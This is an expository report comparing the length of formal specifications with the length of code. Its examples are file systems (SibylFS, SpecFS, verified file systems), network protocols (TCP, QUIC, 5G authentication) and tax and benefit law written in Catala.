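| Ask the owners of the broken code to fix it | Any order | Thousands of repairs, and more at a later upgrade |
| Promise the old order, as the test framework JUnit did | One particular order | The maintainers must keep the order |
| Change the order randomly each time a program starts | Any order | One round of repairs |

The company chose random order, as Python and Go had already done. The repairs had to be made only once, because programs could not come to rely on any particular order if it kept changing. A program can still depend on the randomness itself. Winters mentions code that uses the changing order as a crude random-number generator and would break if the order became stable again.

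Bishop and colleagues suggest a more general form of this method. One could build an implementation that deliberately shows every behavior a loose specification allows, and run existing clients on it. Failing clients would reveal assumptions that the specification doesn't support. The owners could then decide, for each assumption, whether to repair the client or lengthen the specification.

All of this requires access to the clients. In a single repository, a test run finds most of the dependent code, and AI agents that can port half a million lines could probably make thousands of small repairs easily. But the accountant's script is on someone else's computer, and the shop may not know it exists until it fails. For file formats, the clients include documents whose authors have died or gone out of business. A PDF viewer that stopped repairing malformed files would be simpler to specify, but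 its users could no longer open some of their files.

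## File systems: the size of POSIX written down formally

Like PDF viewers, many file systems have existed for decades, and they differ in details that programs rely on. But file systems do have a precise specification, SibylFS, which fits both POSIX and several real operating systems, so we can compare its length with that of code.

### Why the details multiply

A file system keeps named files in nested directories. Programs open, read, write, rename or delete files through requests called system calls. The basic behavior is easy to describe. In *Flashix*, Reif, Pfähler and colleagues (2015) specify a file system for flash memory whose visible state consists of a tree of directories, the contents of the files, and a table of open files. Ridge and colleagues found that most real file systems behave very similarly as long as calls succeed, only one process is running, permissions play no part,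 and paths contain no symbolic links or trailing slash. Much of a complete specification deals with the other cases.

Paths alone are complicated. To find `/home/ana/notes.txt`, the system looks up each part in turn and checks at each directory whether the program may pass through. Any part can be a symbolic link, a small file that contains another path. If the last part is a link, some calls follow it and others act on the link itself, and a trailing slash makes following more likely. If `s1` is a link to a directory and `s2` is a link to `s1`, a request to read the link `s2/` on OS X returns the contents of `s1`. One might expect it to fail instead, because the slash asks for the directory at the end of the chain, and a directory is not a link.

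Error codes differ too. If a program tries to delete a directory with the call meant for files, POSIX requires EPERM ("operation not permitted"), but Linux returns EISDIR ("is a directory").

To test renaming, Ridge and colleagues classified paths by whether they end in a slash, how many slashes they start with, whether they lead to a file, a directory, a link or nothing, and several other properties. A rename involves two paths, so these properties combine in many ways. The team generated about 2,500 test scripts for this one call, compared with around 50 in the official POSIX test suite.

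A specification can grow more slowly than the number of combinations of path and call that it covers. SibylFS first resolves each path in a separate module, which returns one of four kinds of result: a directory, a file, a missing entry in an existing directory, or an error. The rules for each call then refer only to these results. If there were 30 kinds of path and 20 calls, a specification that treated every pair separately would need 600 cases. With four kinds of result, it would need 30 cases for the paths and 80 for the calls, or 110 in total. POSIX repeats common error conditions in the description of each call, and some of the copies had become inconsistent. Ridge and colleagues noticed this because clauses in their specification that should have been uniform were not, and the group that maintains the standard resolved the problems they reported.

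Several programs running at once add another kind of detail. *A Concurrent Specification of POSIX File Systems* (2018) explains that a typical call makes several reads and then one update, and criticizes the standard's description of this as fragmented and ambiguous. For example, suppose a program opens `/a/b/f` when the directory `b` is empty. After the system finds `b` but before it looks for `f`, another program moves `b` to `/c/b` and creates `f` there. The call can succeed, although no file called `/a/b/f` ever existed. SibylFS treats each call as taking effect at a single moment, so under its rules this call would have to fail. A specification that allowed the outcome would have to describe the separate steps.

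### What SibylFS covers

SibylFS covers 21 system calls for files, directories and symbolic links, as well as permissions, users, groups and each process's working directory. It leaves out computer crashes, physical disk errors, most ways of running out of space or other resources, special kinds of files, and signals. It includes calls that race with each other inside the operating system, but Ridge and colleagues did not test the races.

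Some of these exclusions save little text. A disk error can happen at any time, so a loose specification could allow it in one clause. Covering crashes would take far more text, because the specification would have to state which of a program's recent changes may be missing afterwards.

The specification has modes for POSIX, Linux, OS X and FreeBSD. The last three describe what the systems actually do, even where POSIX forbids it or leaves it open. For example, if a program opens a file for appending and then writes at a given position, Linux ignores the position and adds the data at the end. This violates POSIX, but it is a long-standing convention, so software for Linux has to allow for it.

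Ridge and colleagues built the model by running tests, studying where the results differed from the model, and revising it. When they first checked OS X against the POSIX mode, about 5,000 traces failed for the `open` call alone. They spent four to six weeks working out why, then reworked the model to include the new behavior. A single difference in how a system resolves paths can cause thousands of failures, so a large number of failures does not mean that the specification needs much more text.

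*Themis* (2026) describes a tool that derives such a model from the observed behavior of the Linux file system ext2 on a small disk, so nobody has to write it by hand. As with Bun's port, the old program serves as the specification. But the model includes ext2's bugs, so by itself it cannot show that ext2 is wrong.

The final SibylFS test suite has 21,070 tests, and Ridge and colleagues ran it on over 40 combinations of file systems and operating systems. On Linux with ext2, ext3 or ext4, the specification accepted all but 9 of the recorded runs, and most of those 9 failures came from the test environment. On OS X, 34 runs failed. The tests also revealed serious bugs. On FreeBSD, one way of opening a symbolic link returned an error but still replaced the link with a new file, although POSIX requires a failed call to change nothing. On OS X, a version of OpenZFS went into an endless loop when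 a program tried to create a file in a directory it had just deleted.

This kind of testing also makes a long specification easier to judge. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) argues that using specifications as test oracles is simple and under-appreciated, partly because nobody has to write down the expected result of each test. If a specification rejects thousands of runs of a system that people trust, the specification is probably wrong, and the rejected runs show the reviewer where to look. Reviewers don't have this help when a program is new and has no trusted predecessors.

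### Counting the lines

SibylFS has 5,981 non-comment lines of higher-order logic, a notation similar to a functional programming language.

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| File system: what each call does, with its errors | 1,388 |
| POSIX API: processes, open files, overlapping calls | 818 |
| State: directories and file contents | 502 |
| Path resolution | 291 |
| **Four main modules** | **2,999** |
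| Formal properties | 1,103 |
| Types | 888 |
| Support files | 497 |
| Permissions | 208 |
| General definitions (two modules) | 286 |
| **Total** | **5,981** |

To decide whether a file system's behavior is acceptable, a reviewer would need at least the main modules, the types and the permissions, about 4,100 lines in total. Path resolution takes up fewer than 300 of those lines, even though it causes many of the differences between systems. The formal properties are statements about the specification, and the reviewer doesn't need them for this decision.

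Nearly all of the specification's text has some effect. The tests run 98% of the lines they could reach, though a line can run without being necessary.

Code with the same scope as SibylFS is hard to find. Ridge and colleagues point out that the file system a program sees is the combined work of the C library, the operating system and the file system's own code, and that SibylFS specifies only some of what each does. In Linux, for example, a layer shared by all file systems looks up paths, checks permissions and tracks open files. Ext4's own code therefore omits much of what SibylFS specifies, but it includes the disk layout and crash recovery, which SibylFS omits.

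| Text | Lines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| SibylFS without properties and general support | about 4,100 | Four modes, no crashes |
| SpecFS, a small file system in C | about 4,300 | One behavior, in memory, no crashes |
| ext4 | about 50,000 | Disk storage and crash recovery, without the shared Linux layer |
| Btrfs | about 130,000 | The same, with more features |

The figures for ext4 and Btrfs come from *Finding Bugs in File Systems with an Extensible Fuzzing Framework* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2020), and those for SpecFS come from *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues also ranked SpecFS 42nd by length among the 82 file systems in a recent Linux kernel, so about half of them are shorter.

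SibylFS is a twelfth as long as ext4 but almost as long as SpecFS. Most of the difference in length from ext4 therefore comes from the code ext4 needs for disks, speed and recovery. The comparison with SpecFS is somewhat unfair to SibylFS, which describes four modes and has to allow every acceptable error. A specification for Linux alone would be shorter, but Ridge and colleagues don't report by how much. However, counting lines also favors SibylFS, because its lines are denser than lines of C.

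Earlier versions of SibylFS give more direct evidence that the two lengths are close. At each step, SibylFS computes the set of states that the file system may be in next. Ridge and colleagues ran these earlier versions as a working file system under Linux by picking one of the allowed states each time. Unlike the general search program, this one was fast enough to use as a prototype. A clean implementation of the behavior that SibylFS covers therefore needs no more text than SibylFS plus the code to connect it to Linux.

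The model's size doesn't rule out a much shorter specification. But Ridge and colleagues tried to keep the model as simple as possible, and the details that remain, such as which calls follow a link at the end of a path, look more like the rows of the delivery-fee table than like sorting.

### From a specification to a file system

Liu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, with a method called SysSpec that has language models write a file system from a specification. They published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in January 2026. Their example file system, SpecFS, has a specification of 45 modules, from which the models produced 4,300 lines of C. Its design follows AtomFS, an earlier file system with a correctness proof.

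Each module's specification is in structured English. It states what must be true before and after a function runs, which parts of other modules the function may use, and which locks it must hold. (A lock prevents two threads from changing the same data at once.) For difficult functions, it also describes the algorithm. Liu and colleagues report that the specification has fewer lines than the generated code in each of six layers of the file system and for each of ten features they later added from ext4.

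SpecFS has been tested but not proved correct. It failed 64 of 754 tests in a standard suite for Linux file systems, and Liu and colleagues attribute all 64 failures to missing features. A language model also reviewed the code against the specification. SpecFS keeps its data in memory, so crash recovery doesn't apply.

The specifications are shorter than the code even though much of their text says how the program should work. Liu and colleagues print one complete example, for a Linux function that looks up a name in a cache of directory entries. By a rough count, about 80 words state what the function must return, 150 describe the algorithm and 250 describe the locking. The C function has about 30 lines. Some steps of the algorithm correspond to single statements, such as "compare the hash value … if they don't match, skip", which becomes an `if` followed by `continue`. A reviewer interested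 only in the result could read the 80 words much more quickly than the code.

The models needed the rest of the specification, however. Given only the conditions on inputs and results, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly implemented fewer than half of the 40 modules without locking and none of the 5 with locking. Adding descriptions of the interfaces between modules made all 40 correct. Adding locking rules fixed 4 of the other 5, and a loop of review and correction fixed the last. More capable models may need less of this help, in which case the specifications could shrink without any change in behavior.

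Six of the ten ext4 features, including delayed writing and a faster way to find free disk space, change how a file system stores data but not what a program sees when it reads a file. SysSpec needs extra text for each of these six, while SibylFS would need none.

SysSpec's text is also shorter than a complete specification would be because it distinguishes fewer errors. The simplified specification that Liu and colleagues print for creating a file or directory has a single failure case, which returns −1, and so does the generated code they show. POSIX gives separate errors for a missing directory, a name that already exists and a lack of permission, and rules of this kind make up much of the largest module in SibylFS. The ratio of specification to code in SysSpec is therefore weak evidence of how short a complete specification of a POSIX file system could be.

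### What verified file systems leave out

SibylFS doesn't cover crashes, which are the main reason people verify file systems. A crash in the middle of an update can destroy files, and it is hard to test a crash at every possible moment.

A strict rule about crashes, such as requiring each group of disk operations to happen completely or not at all, is short. In *Verifying the DaisyNFS concurrent and crash-safe file system with sequential reasoning*, Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues (2022) built a file server, DaisyNFS, on top of a transaction system that enforces this rule. They could then verify the rest of the server as if it handled one request at a time and the computer never crashed. An MIT thesis, *Verifying a concurrent, crash-safe file system with sequential reasoning*, reports two lines of proof per line of code for that part, compared with twenty for the part that deals with crashes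 and simultaneous requests. DaisyNFS reached at least 60% of the speed of Linux's own file server on the hardest tests and 90% on others, so the strict rule doesn't seem to make it impractically slow.

Mainstream file systems guarantee less. They keep recent changes in memory for a while, and *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they differ in which earlier states they may return to after a crash. If a program changes a file's size three times without asking the system to save it, the file may have any of those sizes after a crash. Kim and colleagues wrote a test oracle that allows for this range of outcomes in 3,585 lines of Python. Adapting it to a particular file system took another 3 lines for ext4 and 35 for Btrfs. Some of the 3,585 lines repeat ordinary behavior that SibylFS also describes, so adding the two lengths would count that behavior twice. Still,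 a POSIX specification that included crashes would probably be a good deal longer than SibylFS.

Verified file systems also leave out parts of POSIX:

| System | Left out or changed |
|---|---|
| Flashix | Its 16 operations include none for symbolic links, and it lists a directory in a single step |
| FSCQ | A program cannot delete a file while it is open, although POSIX allows this |
| DaisyNFS | As a network file server, it leaves path lookup and open files to the client's operating system |

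Listing a directory in one step prevents names from appearing and disappearing during the listing. Reif and colleagues also ran the SibylFS tests on Flashix. Some failed because of a known defect in how Flashix listed directories, and most of the permission tests stopped early, apparently because of the test environment.

### Bugs in verified file systems

Kim and colleagues built Hydra, a tool that looks for bugs in file systems by generating damaged disk images and random sequences of system calls, and building on those that reach new parts of the code. It found 157 new bugs, mostly in popular Linux file systems. Three were in FSCQ and Yxv6, whose developers had proved that these file systems recover correctly from crashes.

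The new bug in FSCQ came from a gap in the proof. FSCQ can write data directly to its place on the disk or record it in a log first, and the proof did not cover mixing the two. A program could create a directory and ask the system to save it, but still lose it in a crash. The developers fixed this by switching off logged writes for file data.

Hydra also found a bug in FSCQ that came from its specification and that another tool had already reported. The Linux call `fdatasync` saves a file's data to disk. FSCQ's specification allowed the file to contain either all the data or nothing if the system crashed, so a program could write 4,000 bytes, call `fdatasync`, and find an empty file after a crash. FSCQ's developers had read the Linux manual differently from Kim and colleagues. Reviewers of the specification could have caught this only by noticing that "all or nothing" is weaker than what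 most programs expect from this call.

According to its developers, both bugs in Yxv6 were in code that the proof didn't cover. One lost a change to a file's size. The other deleted the files in a directory when an empty directory was renamed to that directory's name. POSIX forbids such a rename, and the rule takes only a sentence to state. The developers blamed the unverified code that connects Yxv6 to Linux, not the specification or its proof. To protect users from such bugs, a file system's specification has to describe the calls that programs actually make, and the proof has to cover all the code that handles them.

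*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel for teaching, together with its file system and several programs that run on it. The work includes 724,667 lines about the kernel, of which 85,030 specify its functions. These specifications are more than eight times as long as the usual version of xv6, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Most people would never need to read them, because they mainly describe internal functions and the proof checker ensures that they fit together.

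People do have to review the final theorem and the definitions it uses. In one version, the theorem is that the file system remains consistent through every crash and every order in which simultaneous operations can run. This guarantee is valuable and short to state, but like the bank's conservation rule it is only a partial specification, and a file system that refused every write request would satisfy it.

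## Network protocols: TCP, QUIC and 5G authentication

A file system serves programs on its own computer, but a network protocol also has to work with software that other people wrote and run elsewhere. Its specification can describe the messages each computer may send, or only the service that programs get from the exchange. The service seems much easier to write down. Researchers have written both kinds of specification for TCP, the protocol that carries email and much of the web, so we can compare them.

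Networks deliver data in packets, which can get lost, arrive twice or arrive out of order. TCP uses these packets to provide a reliable stream of bytes in each direction. The sender numbers the bytes, the receiver acknowledges those that arrive, and the sender resends any that aren't acknowledged. Programs use TCP through the Sockets API, a set of functions for opening connections and for sending and receiving data.

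### The size of TCP

The TCP specification by Bishop and colleagues came from Netsem, a project that began around 2000 and took about 11 person-years. This specification, which they call protocol-level, defines which messages a single computer may send and which results its programs may get, whatever arrives from the network. Their service-level specification describes what programs at both ends observe and leaves out TCP's own messages.

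The reference point for code is the implementation in BSD, a family of Unix systems where much of TCP was first developed.

| Text | Lines | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol-level specification | about 9,000 | No comments or blank lines |
| Protocol-level specification | about 26,000 | Comments and blank lines |
| Service-level specification | roughly 30,000 | Comments |
| BSD implementation in C | 15,000 to 20,000 | Possibly comments |

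*A rigorous approach to networking*, by Ridge, Norrish and Sewell, gives the figure for the service-level specification and the same round number for the protocol-level one. Bishop and colleagues say the service-level specification is only marginally shorter than the protocol-level one, so it probably has somewhat fewer than 9,000 lines without comments.

Without comments, the protocol-level specification is about half as long as the BSD code. As with file systems, the reviewer's work shrinks by less than the length does, because the code contains optimizations and lines of logic are denser than lines of code.

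The specification has 194 rules, of which 148 cover calls to the Sockets API. The other 46 cover messages and internal steps. Many of the API rules resemble rows of the delivery-fee table. For example, a server calls `accept` to get the next waiting connection, and the specification has a rule for each situation:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| A connection is waiting | The call returns it |
| None is waiting, and the program is willing to wait | The call waits |
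| None is waiting, and the program asked not to wait | Error EAGAIN |
| The listening socket has closed | Error ECONNABORTED |
| The socket is not listening | Error EINVAL |
| The program has run out of file descriptors | Error EMFILE |
| The socket uses UDP, a simpler protocol without connections | Error EOPNOTSUPP or EINVAL |

The rules for messages are fewer but much longer. The rule for ordinary messages on an open connection takes over 1,000 lines, because resending, limiting the sending speed and estimating delays all affect each other. Bishop and colleagues say they did not try to extract a simple essence of TCP, and doubt that it has one in any useful sense.

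Some of the specification's text describes accidental behavior. BSD has a shortcut for handling the most common messages quickly, which the specification could ignore if it behaved exactly like the longer route. But after a connection receives two gigabytes through the shortcut, for instance, BSD may fail to signal urgent data correctly. The specification has to allow for such differences because the existing implementations are the de facto standard for TCP.

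Accidental differences between systems add little length, however. The specification covers FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP, and only about 260 lines, or 3% of the total, depend on the system. That share might have been higher if the team had tested TCP on Linux and Windows as thoroughly as on FreeBSD.

Some protocols are simpler, such as RIP, which routers use to find paths through a network. Bishop and colleagues report that other researchers could prove RIP correct from its published standard with almost no additions, and that those researchers' model was about 50 times smaller than the TCP specification.

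### Why describing only the service saved so little

At the service level, each direction of a connection is a list of bytes with a few labels, such as whether the sender has closed it. Sending appends bytes to the list. The specification's record for each connection shrinks from 44 fields to 2, because it omits timers, window sizes and sequence numbers.

The text as a whole hardly shrinks because most of it covers things other than the protocol's own rules. The typeset protocol-level specification has 386 pages. About 160 contain the rules for the Sockets API, 125 define types and auxiliary functions, and only 75 contain the rules for the protocol itself. Deleting all 75 would shorten the document by less than a fifth, and they can't all be deleted because programs can observe how connections open, close and fail.

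Hidden messages can also affect visible behavior. TCP messages wait in the same queue as messages of other kinds, and each departing TCP message restarts a timer that may delay the others. The first version of the service-level specification ignored departing TCP messages, so it required the others to leave earlier than real systems send them, and the team had to add the timer.

There are two much shorter descriptions of the service. The first, "The bytes that the receiver has read are always the beginning of the bytes that the sender has sent", is only a partial specification, because a TCP that never delivers anything would satisfy it. The second is "whatever the protocol-level specification allows, with the messages hidden". It is complete in one line, but only for somebody who has the protocol-level specification. Bishop and colleagues rejected it because it would not show the properties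 that programmers rely on, such as bytes arriving in order.

The floor for the service is therefore at most one line above the floor for the protocol. It could be far lower, but showing that would require a shorter description of the Sockets API, which accounts for most of the detail. The service-level text is still easier to understand than its length suggests, because a rule about appending to a list takes less thought than one about sequence numbers and acknowledgments.

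### Checking the TCP specifications against real computers

Bishop and colleagues wrote their specifications decades after TCP, so the main question was whether the specifications matched existing systems. The team built a small isolated network of computers running FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP. Test programs made API calls and sent ordinary, damaged and nonsensical messages, while other tools recorded about 6,000 traces of activity at the API and on the network. On FreeBSD the team also recorded TCP's internal state, which eased the slow search for a run of the specification that matched each trace.

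For UDP, the specification accepted 2,526 of 2,603 traces from the three systems, or 97.0%. For TCP on FreeBSD, it accepted 1,004 of 1,095, or 91.7%. Problems in the checker, mostly a lack of memory, caused 42 of the 91 TCP failures, and faulty tests caused 6. The remaining 43, about 4% of all TCP traces, came from 20 issues in the specification that the team roughly diagnosed but had no time to fix.

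Of the specification's 194 rules, 142 were used in at least one successful check, and the tests were not meant to cover another 32. But most of the traces were short, so they probably didn't exercise everything TCP does when a network is congested.

Checking the service-level specification took an additional step, because recorded traces contain messages and the service has none. The team defined a function that translates a state of the two computers and the network into a stream. Suppose the sender is transmitting the alphabet. The receiving computer holds the letters c to q, which its program has not read yet. The sending computer still holds f to w, because it has received no acknowledgment for them. The stream should then contain c to w. Joining the two sets of letters would repeat f to q, so the function removes the overlap. An early version got this wrong and produced streams with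 repeated or missing text.

The team ran 30 tests between two computers, and all of them passed after corrections. None involved lost, duplicated or reordered packets, although TCP's main purpose is to handle these. The service-level specification is therefore much less thoroughly tested than the protocol-level one.

TCP has changed since then. Between 2015 and 2018, some of the team adapted the protocol-level specification to a new FreeBSD version and checked it with 115 tests that the FreeBSD project had written independently. All passed after small changes, but they had to switch off selective acknowledgment, which FreeBSD now uses, because the specification doesn't cover it.

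Recorded traces can only show that a specification is too strict. One that allowed every message would accept them all. Bishop and colleagues note that to find out whether a specification is too loose, one has to see whether it is strong enough to support proofs about programs or new implementations. (One group had already built a TCP server in the language Haskell that closely follows theirs.)

### QUIC: a specification that judges packets

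McMillan and Zuck (2019), in *Formal specification and testing of QUIC*, found a way to detect some kinds of looseness by testing. They worked while the QUIC standard was still a draft. Google introduced the QUIC protocol to replace TCP and its encryption layer, and the newest version of HTTP, which web browsers use to fetch pages, runs on it.

Their specification is a monitor. It observes the packets that computers exchange, keeps a record of them, and judges whether each new packet is legal. In simplified form, the rule that a sender must never use the same packet number twice looks like this:

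```
before a packet with number N from sender S:
    require that N is not in used(S)
    add N to used(S)
```

An implementation would keep a counter for each connection and add one for every packet. The monitor instead keeps a set of all the packet numbers used so far, so it also accepts a sender that skips numbers. It isn't an abstract implementation, because it doesn't determine when to send a packet or how much data to put in it. To run it as an implementation, someone would have to add a way to make these choices.

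The rules can also generate tests. A program picks a random packet that meets every requirement and sends it to a real server, and the monitor checks the replies. If the server treats a legal packet as an error, either the server is wrong or a rule is too loose. McMillan and Zuck tightened rules when servers reported errors and loosened them when servers sent something harmless that the rules forbade.

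The method relies on each rule applying to all senders. The tester plays either the client or the server, follows the rules, and checks that the other side does too. If a client and a server each follow the rules as long as the other does, they can't break them together, because neither can be the first to break them. In *Compositional Testing of Internet Protocols*, McMillan and Zuck prove a version of this for any number of computers. They blame a violation on the computer that sends the first packet to break the rules. So if a client and a server can break a rule together, some test of one of them alone fails, although random testing may not find that test.

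McMillan and Zuck don't give a line count for their QUIC specification. QUIC packets carry 20 types of frame, such as those for sending data, acknowledging packets or closing a connection, and the specification has a set of requirements for nearly every type. Their simplified rule for packets takes 19 lines, and the one for frames that carry application data takes 14. The specification doesn't describe TLS, the standard protocol QUIC uses to agree on encryption keys, so the tester uses an existing TLS program.

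Tests of servers from four QUIC projects, one of them tested only briefly, found 27 errors: 12 crashes, 13 violations of the specification, and two cases in which a server stopped making progress. Of the 23 errors whose causes were identified, 18 appeared only after unusual sequences of messages, which ordinary tests between existing programs rarely produce.

One server occasionally sent a data frame longer than intended and filled the extra space with whatever was in its memory, which could have included secrets. The monitor detected this because the extra bytes didn't match what the server had previously sent for the same position in the stream. The error occurred about once in 20,000 events, or every 40 minutes of testing.

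Another error exposed a weakness in the draft standard. When a client's network address changes, as when a phone leaves a Wi-Fi network, the server has to send a challenge to the new address before trusting it. One server waited for a timer before sending the challenge, and every further change of address restarted the timer. The tester switched between randomly chosen addresses so quickly that the server never sent the challenge and eventually stopped sending anything. An attacker could cause the same problem by copying a client's packets and resending them from another address, so that some copies arrive before the originals. A later draft included defenses against this attack.

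Crochet, Rousseaux and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying QUIC implementations using Ivy*, later updated the specification to a newer draft and tested seven implementations. (Ivy is the language of the specification.)

### Requirements that outsiders can't observe

McMillan and Zuck found that a large portion, perhaps most, of the statements in the draft standard could not usefully be tested. The standard mostly explains how to build an implementation, so it refers to events inside a computer that are invisible on the network.

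| Requirement in the draft | Difficulty for an observer | Treatment in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| After receiving the server's first packet, a client uses the connection ID in it | Nobody outside can see when the client processed the packet | Applies only to packets that the client could not have sent earlier |
| The numbers of the first packets increase | The network may reorder packets | Left out, since servers accepted any order |
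| A client's first choice of ID for the server is unpredictable | No test can establish this in general | Left out |
| The sender eventually resends lost data | The data may still be on its way | Resending is allowed but not required |

A server that never resent anything would therefore satisfy the specification, though it would be useless on an unreliable network. The specification also leaves out timing, congestion control, the handling of illegal packets and several special features. Because of these omissions, even an exact line count would be weak evidence of how short a complete specification of QUIC could be.

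But requirements that can't be tested from outside can still be specified. With access to the code, we can prove that a program takes its connection IDs from a cryptographic random-number generator, or that it resends a packet if no acknowledgment arrives in time. A reviewer of a verified QUIC program would also need to read these requirements. They refer to timers and internal steps, so they probably save less reading than the packet rules do. McMillan and Zuck conclude that both kinds of description are necessary.

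### 5G: short properties of long models

The most important requirements of some protocols are short. When a phone connects to a mobile network abroad, the visited network can't check the phone's identity alone, because the secret key on the SIM card is known only to the card and the subscriber's own operator, the home network. In 5G AKA, one of the login protocols of 5G, the home network issues a challenge, the phone computes a response with the key, and the visited network passes the messages along. The home network then tells the visited network who the subscriber is and supplies a key for the session. The main security property of such a login fits in a sentence:

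```
If a visited network finishes a login for subscriber S with session key K,
then the phone of S took part in a login with that network and has the same key K.
```

The sentence means nothing, however, without a definition of what the phone and the two networks do. A model of the protocol has to give the contents of every message, the calculations on each side, the counters that prevent the replay of old messages, and the handling of failures. It also has to state which links an attacker can read or change and which operators may be dishonest. This model is much longer than the sentence that states the property.

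In *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (2018), Basin, Dreier and colleagues built such a model from the documents of 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-phone standards. They analyzed it with Tamarin, a tool that either finds an attack on a model or proves that none exists. They had to derive precise security goals from the text, and they found that some goals were missing and that some critical goals hold only under assumptions the standard did not state.

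One of these assumptions concerns the link between the visited and home networks. Suppose Ana and Ben log in through the same visited network at the same time. The home network sends back two confirmations, each with an identity and a key. If nothing ties each confirmation to its login, the visited network may attach Ana's identity to Ben's session, and Ana pays for Ben's calls. A model in which every confirmation automatically reaches the right login rules out this mistake. The property could then be proved, but the proof would not apply to a network that follows only the written standard.

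A reviewer who reads only the property can't detect this, because the property is the right one. The proof shows that the model has the property, but only someone who compares the model with the standard and with real networks can tell whether it describes them. An even simpler mistake is a model in which the home network never replies, which also has the property because no login ever finishes. Modelers usually guard against this by also proving that a login can succeed.

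People verifying a single program can avoid much of this work by proving that the code itself has the property. The code then replaces the model, and reviewers need to read only the property and the assumptions about the program's surroundings. For 5G, the surroundings include other companies' phones and networks, whose code nobody can cover in the proof. The model has to describe their behavior, and it serves as a specification for all of them.

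TCP's correctness can also be stated in one sentence: two computers that follow the protocol-level specification and are connected by an unreliable network provide the service described in the service-level specification. But that sentence depends on a model of the network and two specifications of up to about 9,000 lines each. Bishop and colleagues checked it on 30 traces but think a proof would take several person-years.

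### Deriving specifications from standards automatically

Language models could translate standards into formal specifications far faster than people can, but the standards themselves can be ambiguous or contradictory. Four of the 27 QUIC errors came at least partly from such problems in the draft. One passage seemed to require a closure notice in everything sent after an application closes a connection, while another forbade that notice in the first packets. A faithful translation would reproduce the contradiction, and resolving it during translation would add a decision that nobody had approved.

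Translation errors would also be hard to find, as are the decisions that a prompt leaves open. A reviewer would have to check all 194 TCP rules to catch a few wrong ones. Recorded traces and generated packets can expose some of the errors, but only once there is an implementation to test.

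## Tax, benefit and billing rules

Tax and benefit rules start as a written specification that a parliament enacts and programmers have to follow, whereas people who specify TCP or POSIX have to find out what existing systems do. Such laws are the clearest candidates for a high lower limit on specification size. Legislators settle amounts, age limits and exceptions by negotiation, so readers can't derive them from a shorter principle, and the counting argument applies as it did to the insurer's rates. French military pay, for example, includes 174 bonuses and supplements, according to *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021). Three attempts to modernize the payroll software failed, and at one point some families received a payment of three cents.

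However, laws also repeat themselves, so a specification can be shorter than the statute.

### One provision and its exceptions

Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their home keep some of the profit tax-free. The seller must have owned the home, and used it as a main home, for at least two of the previous five years. Merigoux and colleagues use this section to introduce Catala, a programming language in which code follows each paragraph of a law and states the same rule. In a simplified notation, the paragraphs that cap the tax-free profit look like this:

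```
(b)(1)      cap = 250,000
(b)(2)(A)   exception, if p and q file a joint return:
              cap = 500,000  if (owned(p) or owned(q))
                             and lived(p) and lived(q)
                             and not recent(p) and not recent(q)
(b)(2)(B)   exception, for all other joint returns:
              cap = cap(p) + cap(q), as if p and q were single,
                    but both count as owners if either is one
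```

Here `owned` and `lived` stand for the two-year requirements, and `recent` means the person already used the exclusion for another sale in the past two years. Nearly every part of the rule corresponds to a phrase in the statute. If a couple makes a profit of $400,000 on a home where only one of them lived, their cap is $250,000, so they have to report $150,000 as income. If the drafters had written "either spouse" instead of "both spouses" in the residence condition, the couple would report nothing.

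Still, the three paragraphs are longer than they need to be. Whenever (A) applies, (B) would give the same result, because each spouse would have a cap of $250,000 as a single person. One rule can replace all three:

```
cap = 250,000 x number of people on the return who lived there
                and made no recent sale,
      provided that at least one of them owned the home
```

The remaining details don't follow from anything else: the amount, the two years, the five years, and the choice to let spouses share ownership but not residence. The short rule also doesn't cover a case in a later paragraph, which lets a widow or widower keep the $500,000 cap for two years after the spouse's death if the couple met the conditions just before the death.

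The statute also doesn't state every rule explicitly. A separate regulation counts each of the "two years" as 365 days. The periods of owning the home and living in it don't have to overlap, but the statute only implies this. A complete specification has to state both rules.

### How much Catala's default logic saves

Laws usually state the general rule before the exceptions, whereas programs usually test the special cases first. In Catala, a definition marked as an exception overrides the general one, and the program stops with an error if two definitions apply and neither has priority. Logicians call this kind of reasoning default logic. It saves a few words per exception, because the general rule doesn't need a clause such as "unless (A) or (B) applies". A list in which the first matching row decides, like the delivery-fee table, saves about as much. The greater advantage of Catala's approach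 is that the code keeps the order of the statute, so a lawyer can compare the two paragraph by paragraph.

Judging by size, little of the law seems to be lost when it is translated into code. In France, 27 articles of law and several executive orders define family benefits. The Catala version has 83 definitions and rules, in a file of about 1,500 lines that includes the text of the law. The corresponding file in OpenFisca, the open-source project behind a state-sponsored benefits simulator, has 365 lines of Python. For housing benefits, Merigoux (2022), in *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, reports 106 pages of law and 7,000 lines of code. Printed together, the law and code fill 285 pages, so the code takes up more pages than the law, partly because lawyers who helped design Catala preferred full words to compact symbols.

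Merigoux and colleagues call a Catala program an executable specification. No shorter text exists to prove the program correct against, so they instead proved that the core steps of the compiler are correct. People still have to compare the program with the law.

### Errors in programs and in the law

That comparison found an error in OpenFisca. In France's overseas territories, the income cap for family benefits does not apply to families with one child, and OpenFisca applied it anyway. The exception takes one sentence, and nobody could infer it from the other 26 articles. (*Closing the Loop*, a 2026 paper discussed below, places the error in the software that the family-benefits agency uses for its payments, but the Catala paper places it in OpenFisca.)

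The work on housing benefits revealed mistakes in the legal text. An executive order gave one amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and omitted a table of parameters. The government corrected both in July 2022. As with the FrodoKEM encoder, a proof that a program matched the faulty text could not have revealed the wrong amount.

In French agencies, lawyers normally write a detailed description in prose, and programmers turn it into code, often without going back to the statute. Interviews at one agency showed that programmers then spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. The Catala team has a lawyer and a programmer work through the text together. Coding the housing benefits took 50 hours of this joint work, plus 120 hours of legal research and other programming.

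It is less clear how well lawyers can check such code alone. Merigoux and colleagues showed part of section 121 in Catala to 18 law students who had never programmed, and planted an error by reversing one comparison sign. After a short introduction and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly. Only two of the seven had noticed the error, so the other five approved faulty code. Merigoux and colleagues find the result encouraging after a two-hour course. Specialists would probably do better, since these were French students reading American law.

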